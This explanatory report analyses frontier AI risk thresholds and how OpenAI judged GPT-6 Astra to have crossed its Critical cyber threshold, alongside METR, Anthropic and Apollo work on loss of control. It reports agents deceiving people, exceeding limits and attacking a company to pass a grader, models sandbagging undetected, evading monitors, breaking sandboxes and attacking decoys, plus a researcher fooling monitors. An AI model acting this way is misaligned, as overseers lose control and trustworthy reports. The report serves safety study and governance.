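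Google DeepMind has two higher levels, both about AI research. A model reaches one if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the other if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic's original 2023 policy had a threshold for self-replication. According to the changelog in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company reduced it to a "checkpoint" in October 2024. Reaching the checkpoint would prompt more testing but no longer automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that self-replication at the level it first had in mind did not justify stronger safeguards.

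The July 2026 version has two thresholds related to loss of control. One, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and to deceive. The systems must also plausibly be able to carry out sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might influence how developers train its successors.

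Unlike OpenAI's tiers, this threshold depends partly on access. A company could cross it by giving an existing model more to do, without training a new one. But Anthropic promises little in response. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company commits to describing its models' capabilities and its monitoring. Anthropic also recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. It expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it.

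In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers it unlikely that its models have strong covert capabilities, and very unlikely that they have severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment. If they did have such misalignment, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Its argument therefore depends heavily on the models not being misaligned in this way, which is the hardest part for an outsider to check.

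The other threshold concerns automated research. A company's models meet it if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also meet it if automation plausibly accounts for much of a doubling in the rate of AI progress, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Doubling the rate means fitting two years' progress into one. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold each year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled rate.

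Anthropic has found it hard to tell whether its models have reached such a threshold. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming difficult to rule out that they had reached an earlier version of the threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than the company liked. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

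On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Counting expected progress gives Anthropic some time to prepare, whereas Google DeepMind's acceleration level is met only once the acceleration has happened.

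### How good the evidence is

In their October 2026 review, Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall and also rated the evidence for each ability. Three of them scored every study on whether it measured what it was supposed to, whether it covered the whole ability and whether the results would hold in real use.

Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, though it was often unclear whether a model was pursuing a goal or following a pattern that the prompt suggested. The evidence on self-replication was "speculative" because there were only two studies and they disagreed. Situational awareness was "weakly implausible", but stricter scoring would make it "highly implausible" and more generous scoring could make it "weakly plausible". It is hard to assess because a model may answer questions about itself correctly from memorised facts.

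The evidence for awareness is therefore rather different from the evidence for stealth, though both are among Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's main concerns. Newer evidence has already made parts of the review out of date. For example, Uuk and colleagues considered reward hacking unconfirmed under natural conditions, but in July 2026 agents attacked a real company, largely to get past a grader.

No study scored high on whether its results would hold in real use. Uuk and colleagues warn that this may never change for the most dangerous abilities, because no responsible researcher would let a model try to spread across the real internet. A developer that waited for strong evidence might not apply safeguards until after an accident. This is a reason to prefer wordings like Google DeepMind's, under which a model reaches the threshold when the company can no longer rule the danger out.

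OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that it hides messages inside ordinary-looking text.

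By the wording of the tiers, this puts Astra close to Tier 2 for evasion but perhaps not in it, because "sometimes" falls short of "reliably". OpenAI also found that Astra was better aligned than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Better behaviour would explain the drop, but if the flags depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that was harder to see.

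### What a capability threshold leaves out

Astra's results show why a threshold for loss of control is hard to set. A capability threshold concerns what a model could do, but the risk also depends on how often the model attempts it, what it can access and whether anyone would notice.

Suppose a model attempts something harmful in one of every 100,000 tasks, and monitoring misses 1% of the attempts. Over 10 million tasks, it makes 100 attempts and one goes unnoticed. If a newer model makes half as many attempts but monitoring misses 5% of them, 2.5 go unnoticed over the same number of tasks. The newer model is therefore more dangerous, even though it is better aligned. OpenAI's results don't allow this calculation for Astra, because most of the evasions occurred in tests where the company had told the model to evade its monitors.

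Access can matter more than either number. A Tier 3 model that summarises news articles and has no tools can do little harm, while a Tier 1 model with an administrator's password could delete a company's records by mistake. Cyber thresholds have this problem too, but it is less serious for misuse, because developers can safely assume that some users will want to do harm. They can't assume that every model will, because they would then have to treat a reliable model as if it were trying to escape.

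### METR's question about companies

In its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR assessed whether the agents inside an AI company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. This required looking at means, motive and opportunity together, rather than grading a model. METR had access to internal models at four leading developers and to private information about how the companies used them.

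According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

The evidence on motive was mixed. Agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of agents taking extreme steps to gain lasting power. METR gave little weight to laboratory demonstrations of misalignment and relied more on real incidents, which avoids some of the weaknesses that Uuk and colleagues found.

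A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, to judge how much opportunity a real one would have. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but had the advantage of planning in private. The models needed to write out their reasoning to do anything difficult. METR concluded that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the planning notes, and that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors as the researcher did.

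METR judged that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. The July attack was consistent with this, since the agents went unnoticed for days while nobody was looking for them.

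The finding about monitors may be the first to become outdated, because it depended on models' reasoning being readable, and Astra has more control over what it writes. OpenAI's results suggest that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, METR's argument would still hold for the hardest tasks.

METR thinks assessing companies periodically is more promising than the usual practice of assessing each model on its release. This seems right for loss of control, since a model can do damage before its release and a company can change its monitoring at any time. But METR's conclusion is a judgement rather than a fixed threshold, so a company that wanted an if-then rule would still have to decide which findings should trigger which safeguards.

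### Managing access instead

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research propose working on the part of the problem that people can already control. They focus on an AI system's deployment context (its purpose and the environment in which it runs), affordances and permissions. They set aside capabilities and propensities because, they argue, nobody understands well enough how these lead to loss of control.

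A water company that wants an agent to check its invoices would first ask whether the context is high-stakes, which it is if the office network connects to the pumps, and how a failure might spread from one system to another. It would then ask whether the agent needs each of its affordances. Checking invoices requires access to the accounts but not to the pumps, so the company should cut the connection to the pumps. If the agent needs email, the company would list everything an email account makes possible, including writing to suppliers, and might then let the agent only read messages. Managers would weigh the time saved against having one fewer person looking at each payment before letting the agent pay invoices.

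These measures don't require knowing whether the agent is misaligned, and they would also limit the damage from an ordinary malfunction. A company could adopt them this week, without waiting for better tests.

The method works only if the company knows what its agent can reach. The July agents reached the internet even though OpenAI had meant to keep them off it. They also pooled what they found, so checking each agent's permissions separately would have missed what the group could do. Stix and colleagues expect that future systems might acquire access themselves or manipulate poorly informed users into granting it.

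Commercial pressure also works against the method, because an agent that can pay invoices is more useful than one that can only read them, and a competitor may let its agent pay. Stix and colleagues think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough ability and access to cause loss of control once something triggers it. People would then have to prevent loss of control indefinitely, through testing, monitoring, restrictions and emergency plans.

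A company also cannot ignore capability for long, because a model that is better at breaking out needs a stronger sandbox. Stix and colleagues deliberately set no capability thresholds, so a company that follows their advice still has to test whether its barriers would hold.

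## How developers judge that a model has crossed a cyber threshold

Thresholds such as OpenAI's Critical level describe attacks on well-defended systems that people depend on, which testers can't attack. Developers therefore test skills they expect to accompany the ability to carry out such attacks, then judge how much the results prove. OpenAI made this judgment about its GPT-6 Astra model between 7 August and 1 September 2026 and published enough of the evidence for outsiders to compare it with the wording of the threshold.

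### From test scores to a decision

Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI first runs each new frontier model through automated tests that are easy to repeat. These tests are proxies for the capability in question. For example, one might count how many known software flaws a model can exploit, on the assumption that a model good at this could also do damage outside the laboratory. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance, which is a score it takes as a sign that the model may have reached the capability.

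OpenAI checks the results of its automated tests with slower, more expensive "deep dives". Human experts may try to draw out the model's full capabilities, or an outside organisation may run its own tests. Staff then compile a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group can decide that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for more evidence. It weighs all the evidence together without applying a formula, so a model can exceed an indicative score without OpenAI classifying it as High or Critical. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

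The first models to go through version 2 were o3 and o4-mini, and the group found that neither reached High in any category, according to OpenAI. By December 2025, Axios reported, the company was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. It first treated a model as High in that category in February 2026.

### Why a low score proves little

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out its abilities. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should use the model's highest settings, the best available supporting software, and a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons, all of which a determined attacker would look for.

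How a developer counts refusals can determine whether a model's score crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 63% on a set of biology troubleshooting questions, well below the indicative threshold of 80%, but that it had refused to answer many of them. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%. The true figure presumably lies somewhere between, so the raw score alone would have been weak evidence that Astra was below the threshold.

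Computing budgets have a similar effect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its shorter hacking tasks so that it can compare results over time. AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the results therefore understate what the models can do.

A low score on a cyber test may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers failed to bring it out. Developers can conclude that the model is below the threshold only if they have good reason to reject the second explanation. A high score is easier to interpret, because a model that has built a working exploit has the ability to do so, unless it cheated or remembered the answer.

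Even a genuine high score may not show that a model has crossed the threshold, because most proxy tests are easier than the attacks the threshold describes. If a model can't exploit a flaw when testers tell it where the flaw is, and they have elicited its abilities well, it almost certainly can't find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems. But a model that does exploit the flaw might still be unable to find one for itself. OpenAI likewise says in its governance framework that some tests can help rule a threshold out, but that passing them does not establish that a model has reached it.

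A model can therefore become too capable for the easy tests to measure before anyone has finished building harder ones. OpenAI says it has treated models in this position as having crossed the threshold, "even in the absence of direct evidence". The alternative would be to keep developing a possibly dangerous model with weaker protections until there was evidence. Treating a model as dangerous too early causes delays and hinders legitimate users, but the company can reverse that later. The rule also gives developers a reason to build better tests, since only a good test can show that a harmless model does not need the extra safeguards, but it may equally tempt them to accept a weak test.

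*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, agrees with OpenAI that its test results are a lower bound on what a model can do, but points out that safety requires an upper bound. It suggests adding a buffer to allow for better elicitation later. For example, if a company's threshold were 50% on a test and improved software might add 15 points, the company would treat a score of 35% as crossing the threshold. OpenAI's governance framework mentions "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't give their size.

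### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI first announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It cited several days of internal tests and the views of experts, but gave no scores. On 18 August it reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold, and on 1 September it said it now believed Astra did.

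The company had already tightened its controls in August, so the new wording changed less in practice than it might seem. But a developer needs evidence for each part of the threshold to say that a model "meets" it, and can say it "cannot rule out" the capability just because the evidence against it is too weak.

The most striking result was a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a public test built from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a description, the code that fixed it and the usual tools for studying such software, and must write a working exploit. The test gives partial credit for intermediate progress. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous best model at this work, scored 78.5%.

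The perfect score is less impressive for two reasons. First, the model gets five attempts at each flaw, and one complete success earns full credit. A model that succeeded in half its attempts would have about a 97% chance of full credit on a flaw (1 − 0.5^5), so the score indicates little about reliability. Second, OpenAI suspects contamination, meaning that Astra's training data may have included the flaws. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but succeeded with a different known flaw that it recalled. Recalling an old flaw could still help a real attacker, but it is a different ability from solving a new problem.

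OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports that Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol 5.5%. The drop from 100% doesn't cleanly measure contamination, because the new flaws may be harder and OpenAI describes the results as rates of complete success, with no mention of partial credit. Comparing the two models is more useful, since neither could have memorised these flaws, and Astra's score was about seven times Sol's. Astra also found and used two zero-days that the testers had not known about.

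Astra's lead was smaller on some other tests. It scored 42.4% against Sol's 30.3% on ExploitGym, the test from the July incident, and 85.4% against 79.1% on SEC-Bench Pro, which measures whether a model can find flaws in two JavaScript engines. But it did much better than Sol at working out how a program functions without seeing its source code, solving 88.0% of tasks at the first attempt against 55.9%.

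Sandbox Bench, a new internal test, bears directly on loss of control. Its 22 targets are modelled on software that OpenAI uses internally, including programs that run code and others that filter network traffic. Astra broke into ten of them and Sol into one. OpenAI says its security does not rely on this software alone because further barriers surround it, but the result suggests that a sandbox adequate for Sol may not be adequate for Astra.

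### Experts and outside testers

In the expert tests, OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unreported flaws in widely used software. Astra could use the web and up to 64 helper agents. The experts monitored safety and checked the results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the research, which people working with an AI agent usually do.

Astra broke through a browser's defences after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In the second test, Astra gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers and has not named the products.

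Irregular, the outside security company, tested Astra on real software and hardware without planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Astra found a way to run its own code on servers that use a popular database program, including the program's latest release. It also broke into a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so the attack would not have been enough against an ordinary installation.

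Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in Irregular's top category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These results seem to contradict OpenAI's expert tests, but the companies may mean different things by "hardened", and Irregular may have given Astra less time or fewer helper agents. If Astra really broke into the official release of a hardened browser, it has that ability despite its failures in Irregular's tests, and the open question is how many other systems it could break into.

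### Matching the evidence to the wording

A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions, one about zero-day exploits and one about whole attacks. OpenAI did not say which condition Astra met, though its summary of the decision paraphrases the first.

| Part of the threshold | Best published evidence | How well it is supported |
|---|---|---|
| Finds zero-days | Unknown flaws in a browser, an operating system and several of Irregular's targets | Well |
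| Builds "functional" exploits | Working attacks on the browser's official release and on a hardened operating system | Well, but without a success rate |
| "Of all severity levels" | Flaws ranging from unauthorised changes to a phone's text messages to control of a database server | Fairly well, though nobody has published a breakdown |
| "Many hardened real-world critical systems" | One browser and one operating system | Least well |
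| "Without human intervention" | Experts gave no ideas or directions during the research | Mostly |
| Novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets (the second condition) | 59% average success on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios | Weakly |

Within the first condition, the evidence is weakest on "many". "Many systems" most naturally means many different systems, but OpenAI's 20 recent flaws are all in the same JavaScript engine. Irregular's results cover a wider range of products, but not fully hardened ones. The evidence would look much stronger if "many systems" meant many machines, since a single flaw in a common operating system may affect millions of them.

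The evidence on human intervention also has a small gap. In the browser test, people noticed that Astra had beaten a weakened version and gave Astra a new task. They did not tell it how to succeed, and an attacker would surely have noticed the problem when the exploit failed, but a model working entirely alone would have had to discover it for itself.

The published evidence on the second condition does not show that Astra's strategies were new or that the scenarios involved hardened targets. This gap matters less because a model needs to meet only one condition.

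OpenAI's conclusion therefore goes slightly beyond its published evidence, though it may have more that it hasn't published. The classification still seems right under the company's own rule, which it treats as met if such a capability can't be ruled out. After the expert tests, nobody could have ruled out that Astra would succeed against many other hardened systems.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

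Anthropic had faced a similar problem when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Anthropic said the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic assesses its models against its own capability tiers, but under OpenAI's threshold this claim would be better evidence for "many" systems than anything OpenAI has published about Astra.

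The company relied on real software partly because the standard tests had become too easy. Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking exercises, according to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. CyBench therefore can't measure how much further the model's ability goes.

Work on real targets raised a different doubt, because outsiders could not easily repeat it. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who accepted some of the results but thought the announcement seemed overhyped. The sceptic complained that people could not evaluate the model for themselves, and that the test conditions and the role people had played were unclear. These were reasonable questions at the time, and OpenAI's account of its expert tests answers some of them for Astra by giving the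 hours, the tools and the rules for the people involved.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index, which mostly measured how well models exploit flaws they already know about. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some of the earlier disagreement over whether the two models were equally good came from confusing two versions of Mythos. The early version was close to GPT-5.5, while the one Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

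Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was a leap in *finding* flaws. The number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities among 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the increase may partly reflect more searching. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models were too. The clearest improvements were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

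Epoch AI was asking how far Mythos had moved beyond other models, whereas a capability threshold concerns what a model can do. If earlier models could already find most of the same flaws, Mythos was a smaller advance, but it could still have crossed a threshold, and its predecessors may have been closer to one than their developers realised.

Anthropic's next model in the series, Mythos 5, was only modestly better at cyber tasks by the company's own description. Irregular's multi-stage scenarios allow a rough comparison, because Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that scores from different companies were comparable:

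| Model | Average success on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |

Epoch AI made that check in June, before Astra's result. There are only ten scenarios, so small gaps mean little. OpenAI's launch announcement also compares Astra with Anthropic's models on ExploitGym, but it leaves out the Mythos models. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.4% there, about the same as Sol.

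### The UK's simulated networks

Benchmarks like ExploitBench test one skill at a time. To see whether a model can carry an attack from one stage to the next, AISI built simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and must reach a protected database and steal the data. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how testers group the steps into nine milestones so they can measure progress even when an attack fails.

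Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 of the steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Within a month GPT-5.5 had finished in two of ten runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and AISI later gave GPT-5.5's total as three of ten. These are too few runs to show whether Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 was better.

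A later version of Mythos Preview completed the first range in six of ten attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. The earlier version had failed every attempt at Cooling Tower. That range simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but the earlier version got stuck in the office network and never reached the part that the range was meant to test. Taking its failure as proof that Mythos couldn't attack industrial systems would have been the mistake that rule-out reasoning is supposed to prevent. The improvement came without a new product, so a developer that tests only once before release may miss it.

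The successes came on AISI ranges that had no staff trying to stop the attack and no defensive software, and where a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The results are good evidence that a model can sustain a long attack without help, but they provide little evidence about hardened targets, which both of OpenAI's conditions for Critical specify.

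OpenAI's expert tests fill only part of this gap. A hardened browser has strong technical protections, but nobody monitors it for intruders. Irregular's smaller exercises include a set on evading detection, where Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%, although Astra had improved on Sol at nearly everything else. That suggests an alert security team might still stop an attack that got past the software. AISI says it is adding active defences to its ranges, though in July it still listed their absence as a limitation.

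### Tests that models outgrow

Cyber tests soon become too easy to be useful. In June, Epoch AI listed ExploitBench among the new benchmarks that could still separate the best models. By September, Astra had a perfect score on it, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. OpenAI has retired the two automated tests it used for the High threshold because models had become too good at them.

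AISI has the same difficulty with its shorter tasks. It estimates the longest task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did so well that AISI could no longer measure them properly. It had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all of them every time, even with the limit on tokens.

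Testing models on real software may be better than writing harder tests, because real software has no fixed list of problems that models could exhaust. Irregular's challenges use real software, and most of the medium and hard ones remained unsolved. But scores from different months are harder to compare, because the software changes as its makers repair it.

More realistic tests can also be dangerous. In late July, AISI ran 122 trials with seven models on two of its ranges, and investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the trials, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Cutting tests off from the internet reduces this risk, and OpenAI now runs ExploitGym entirely offline. But a real attacker would have internet access, so an offline test may underestimate what the model could do in practice.

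### Cheating and hiding

Cheating makes a model look more able than it is. When OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitGym, it counted a success only if another AI agent confirmed that the model had used the intended flaw. OpenAI also built traps from ExploitGym's hardest tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when it couldn't solve the problem. OpenAI first reported that Sol did so in 56% of tests, then gave the figure as 48% in its launch announcement two days later. Astra did so in none of the tests, which is encouraging evidence about its behaviour and makes its other scores somewhat easier to trust.

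Tests can leak answers even without an attack. In a biology test that OpenAI has now retired, some versions of the model used the name of a setting in the test software to work out how many correct answers to expect, a number that was supposed to be secret.

Deliberate underperformance is usually more worrying for a safety decision than cheating, because it could lead a company to put too few safeguards on a model, while cheating may lead it to add more than the model needs. When testers told Astra to underperform and hide it, monitors that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases on one test and none on another, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI conceded that it probably could not reliably catch this behaviour if Astra tried it covertly.

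Astra also often recognises tests. Apollo Research found that it mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one level of reasoning effort and in 51% at the highest. This makes the results a less certain guide to real use, though recognising a test doesn't mean trying to fail it.

This casts little doubt on the finding that Astra meets the Critical cyber threshold, since a model can't fake a working exploit by underperforming. It matters more for OpenAI's negative findings, such as its conclusion that Astra has not reached High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI's fallback is to assume a cautious upper estimate, but this helps only if testers suspect that something is wrong.

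### Developers as their own judges

OpenAI chose most of Astra's tests, ran many of them and decided what the results meant. For several biology tests, it published the score that would have suggested a Critical capability. It gives no such scores in its account of the cyber tests, so readers can't tell whether Astra reached a score that OpenAI had set beforehand or whether the company decided after seeing the results.

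Developers have commercial reasons to classify a model too low or too high. A high classification can delay a product, but it can also make the model seem formidable, which may be good for business. OpenAI's decision on Astra delayed parts of the model's development and release, so it is unlikely to have been only advertising. A decision that a model is below a threshold deserves more suspicion, because it lets the company proceed and outsiders usually see less of the evidence.

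Outside testers can partly check developers' judgements. Irregular published results that qualify OpenAI's claims, including the lack of any success against fully hardened targets. AISI similarly qualified claims about Mythos by noting that AISI's test networks had no defenders. But both testers depend on developers for early access to models, and neither decides how to classify them.

The zero-days may eventually provide a better check. OpenAI and Irregular have been reporting the flaws Astra found to the makers of the affected software. Once those flaws are fixed and the details are public, other experts could judge how serious they were and how well defended the targets had been. This would be too late to affect Astra's release, but it would show whether OpenAI's testers had judged the evidence well.

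## What crossing a threshold led to, and what thresholds missed

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to test this rule. OpenAI concluded on 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and released the model four weeks later. OpenAI says some work stopped during those four weeks while other work continued.

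| When | What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the July attack | Stopped running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet | The attack on Hugging Face |
| For two weeks after the attack | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training | The attack |
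| 7 August | Paused Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls | Astra's test results |
| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold, but continued smaller ones | Both |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| 1 September | Designated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | Further tests |
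| 3 September | Released Astra, but limited its advanced cyber capabilities to selected users | The judgement of 1 September |

OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the attack and the need to harden its training systems, although the pause resembles the halt that the framework requires. Astra's test results led to a narrower pause, which covered only the Astra work that did not meet the new controls.

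### Whether OpenAI kept the halt rule

Suppose a restaurant must close its kitchen until the manager specifies a hygiene standard. One morning he writes the standard, switches off the two fridges that fail it, and goes on cooking. If writing the standard was enough to reopen, he has kept the rule without a closure that any customer would notice.

OpenAI's case is similar. On 7 August OpenAI announced isolated test environments, tighter limits on networks and tools, better protection for model weights and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. If these controls amounted to a Critical standard, the halt required by OpenAI's framework could have begun and ended that day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down" Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, but the framework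 requires a halt.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI's controls in early August were a finished Critical standard or a first attempt at one. Version 2 includes examples of safeguards for a High standard but leaves the Critical standard for later. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the preceding weeks, and that many Astra workloads did not yet meet them.

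A complete halt would have kept OpenAI from running Astra to find out whether it was Critical and whether the safeguards worked. Exempting testing therefore makes sense, and "development" may not cover testing anyway. But some of the Astra work that continued was training, which is development on any reading. OpenAI seems to have let work continue if it met the new controls, which is a milder rule than the one it had published. The milder rule may well be better, but OpenAI could have written it into the framework beforehand, since it had said it would update the document before any model reached Critical.

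OpenAI justifies the release by saying that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is the framework's test for deploying a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's corporate restructuring, points out that the board's Safety and Security Committee is supposed to be able to stop a model's release, and calls the July attack the most significant test yet of that arrangement. OpenAI's posts about pausing and releasing Astra don't mention the committee, so they offer no evidence of whether the arrangement worked.

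Other critics doubt the value of such pauses. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some of their work but "neither is stopping", and that the industry had settled on the blander word "pacing". Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that a company's promise to stop later, once the situation is dangerous, is hard to believe, and that slowing down now at some sacrifice would be more convincing. Astra is mixed evidence. OpenAI accepted delays and expense, but it restarted its large run four days before it formally designated the model Critical.

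### Safeguards against misuse

OpenAI says its safeguards for a Critical model must cover two pathways to severe harm. In one, a malicious person uses the model to attack somebody. In the other, the model takes harmful actions that nobody authorised. The second pathway exists during development as well as after release.

OpenAI tested its models' refusals by trying to trick them into giving cyber help that its rules forbid. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would get through at least once about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915^10). Real attempts aren't independent, and an answer may not be useful, so this calculation only illustrates why refusals can't be the only safeguard.

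OpenAI therefore adds other safeguards. Classifiers, smaller models trained to recognise particular kinds of content, check for cyber abuse while Astra is running, and staff check for it afterwards. Astra behaves more cautiously with accounts that seem risky, and OpenAI considers more context when monitoring them, because an attacker can split a suspicious request into several innocent-looking ones. For advanced security work, OpenAI first gave access to a small group of testers, with defenders in its Daybreak Blue programme to follow. The benchmark results OpenAI published in September reflect what Astra can do with Daybreak Blue access, so an ordinary user should get less help with hacking than those scores suggest.

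Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these safeguards may also slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some that have nothing to do with security. If the monitor interrupts a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but if it interrupts a program using Astra through OpenAI's developer interface, the task stops.

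### Unauthorised action and the decoy test

For the second pathway, one of OpenAI's tests looked at what Astra does after an automatic reviewer has rejected an action it proposed. The model could stop, look for a safer way, retry a similar command or exploit a weakness in the set-up to avoid the reviewer. OpenAI counted the last two as failures. It reports that Astra never tried to get round the reviewer.

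The other test used the decoys built from ExploitGym's hardest tasks. Sol ran without its production safeguards and attacked the decoys in 56% of runs, by OpenAI's first count. Astra never attacked them and still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

This is good evidence that Astra is less inclined than Sol to do what the July agents did, but weaker evidence about how Astra would behave elsewhere. OpenAI's September post doesn't give the number of runs, and a small test could show zero attempts even if the true rate were well above zero. If 1% of runs would lead to an attack, the chance of seeing none in 300 runs would be about 5% (0.99^300). At that rate, about 200 of 20,000 agents would attack, and the July message board started with a note from a single agent.

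The test also resembles a problem OpenAI had just been working on. After July, the company expanded training that rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and it put many of these changes into its next models. A model might learn to behave well on impossible hacking tasks without learning to do so more generally. Astra also often recognises that it is being tested, and a system left open next to an impossible task may look like a trap.

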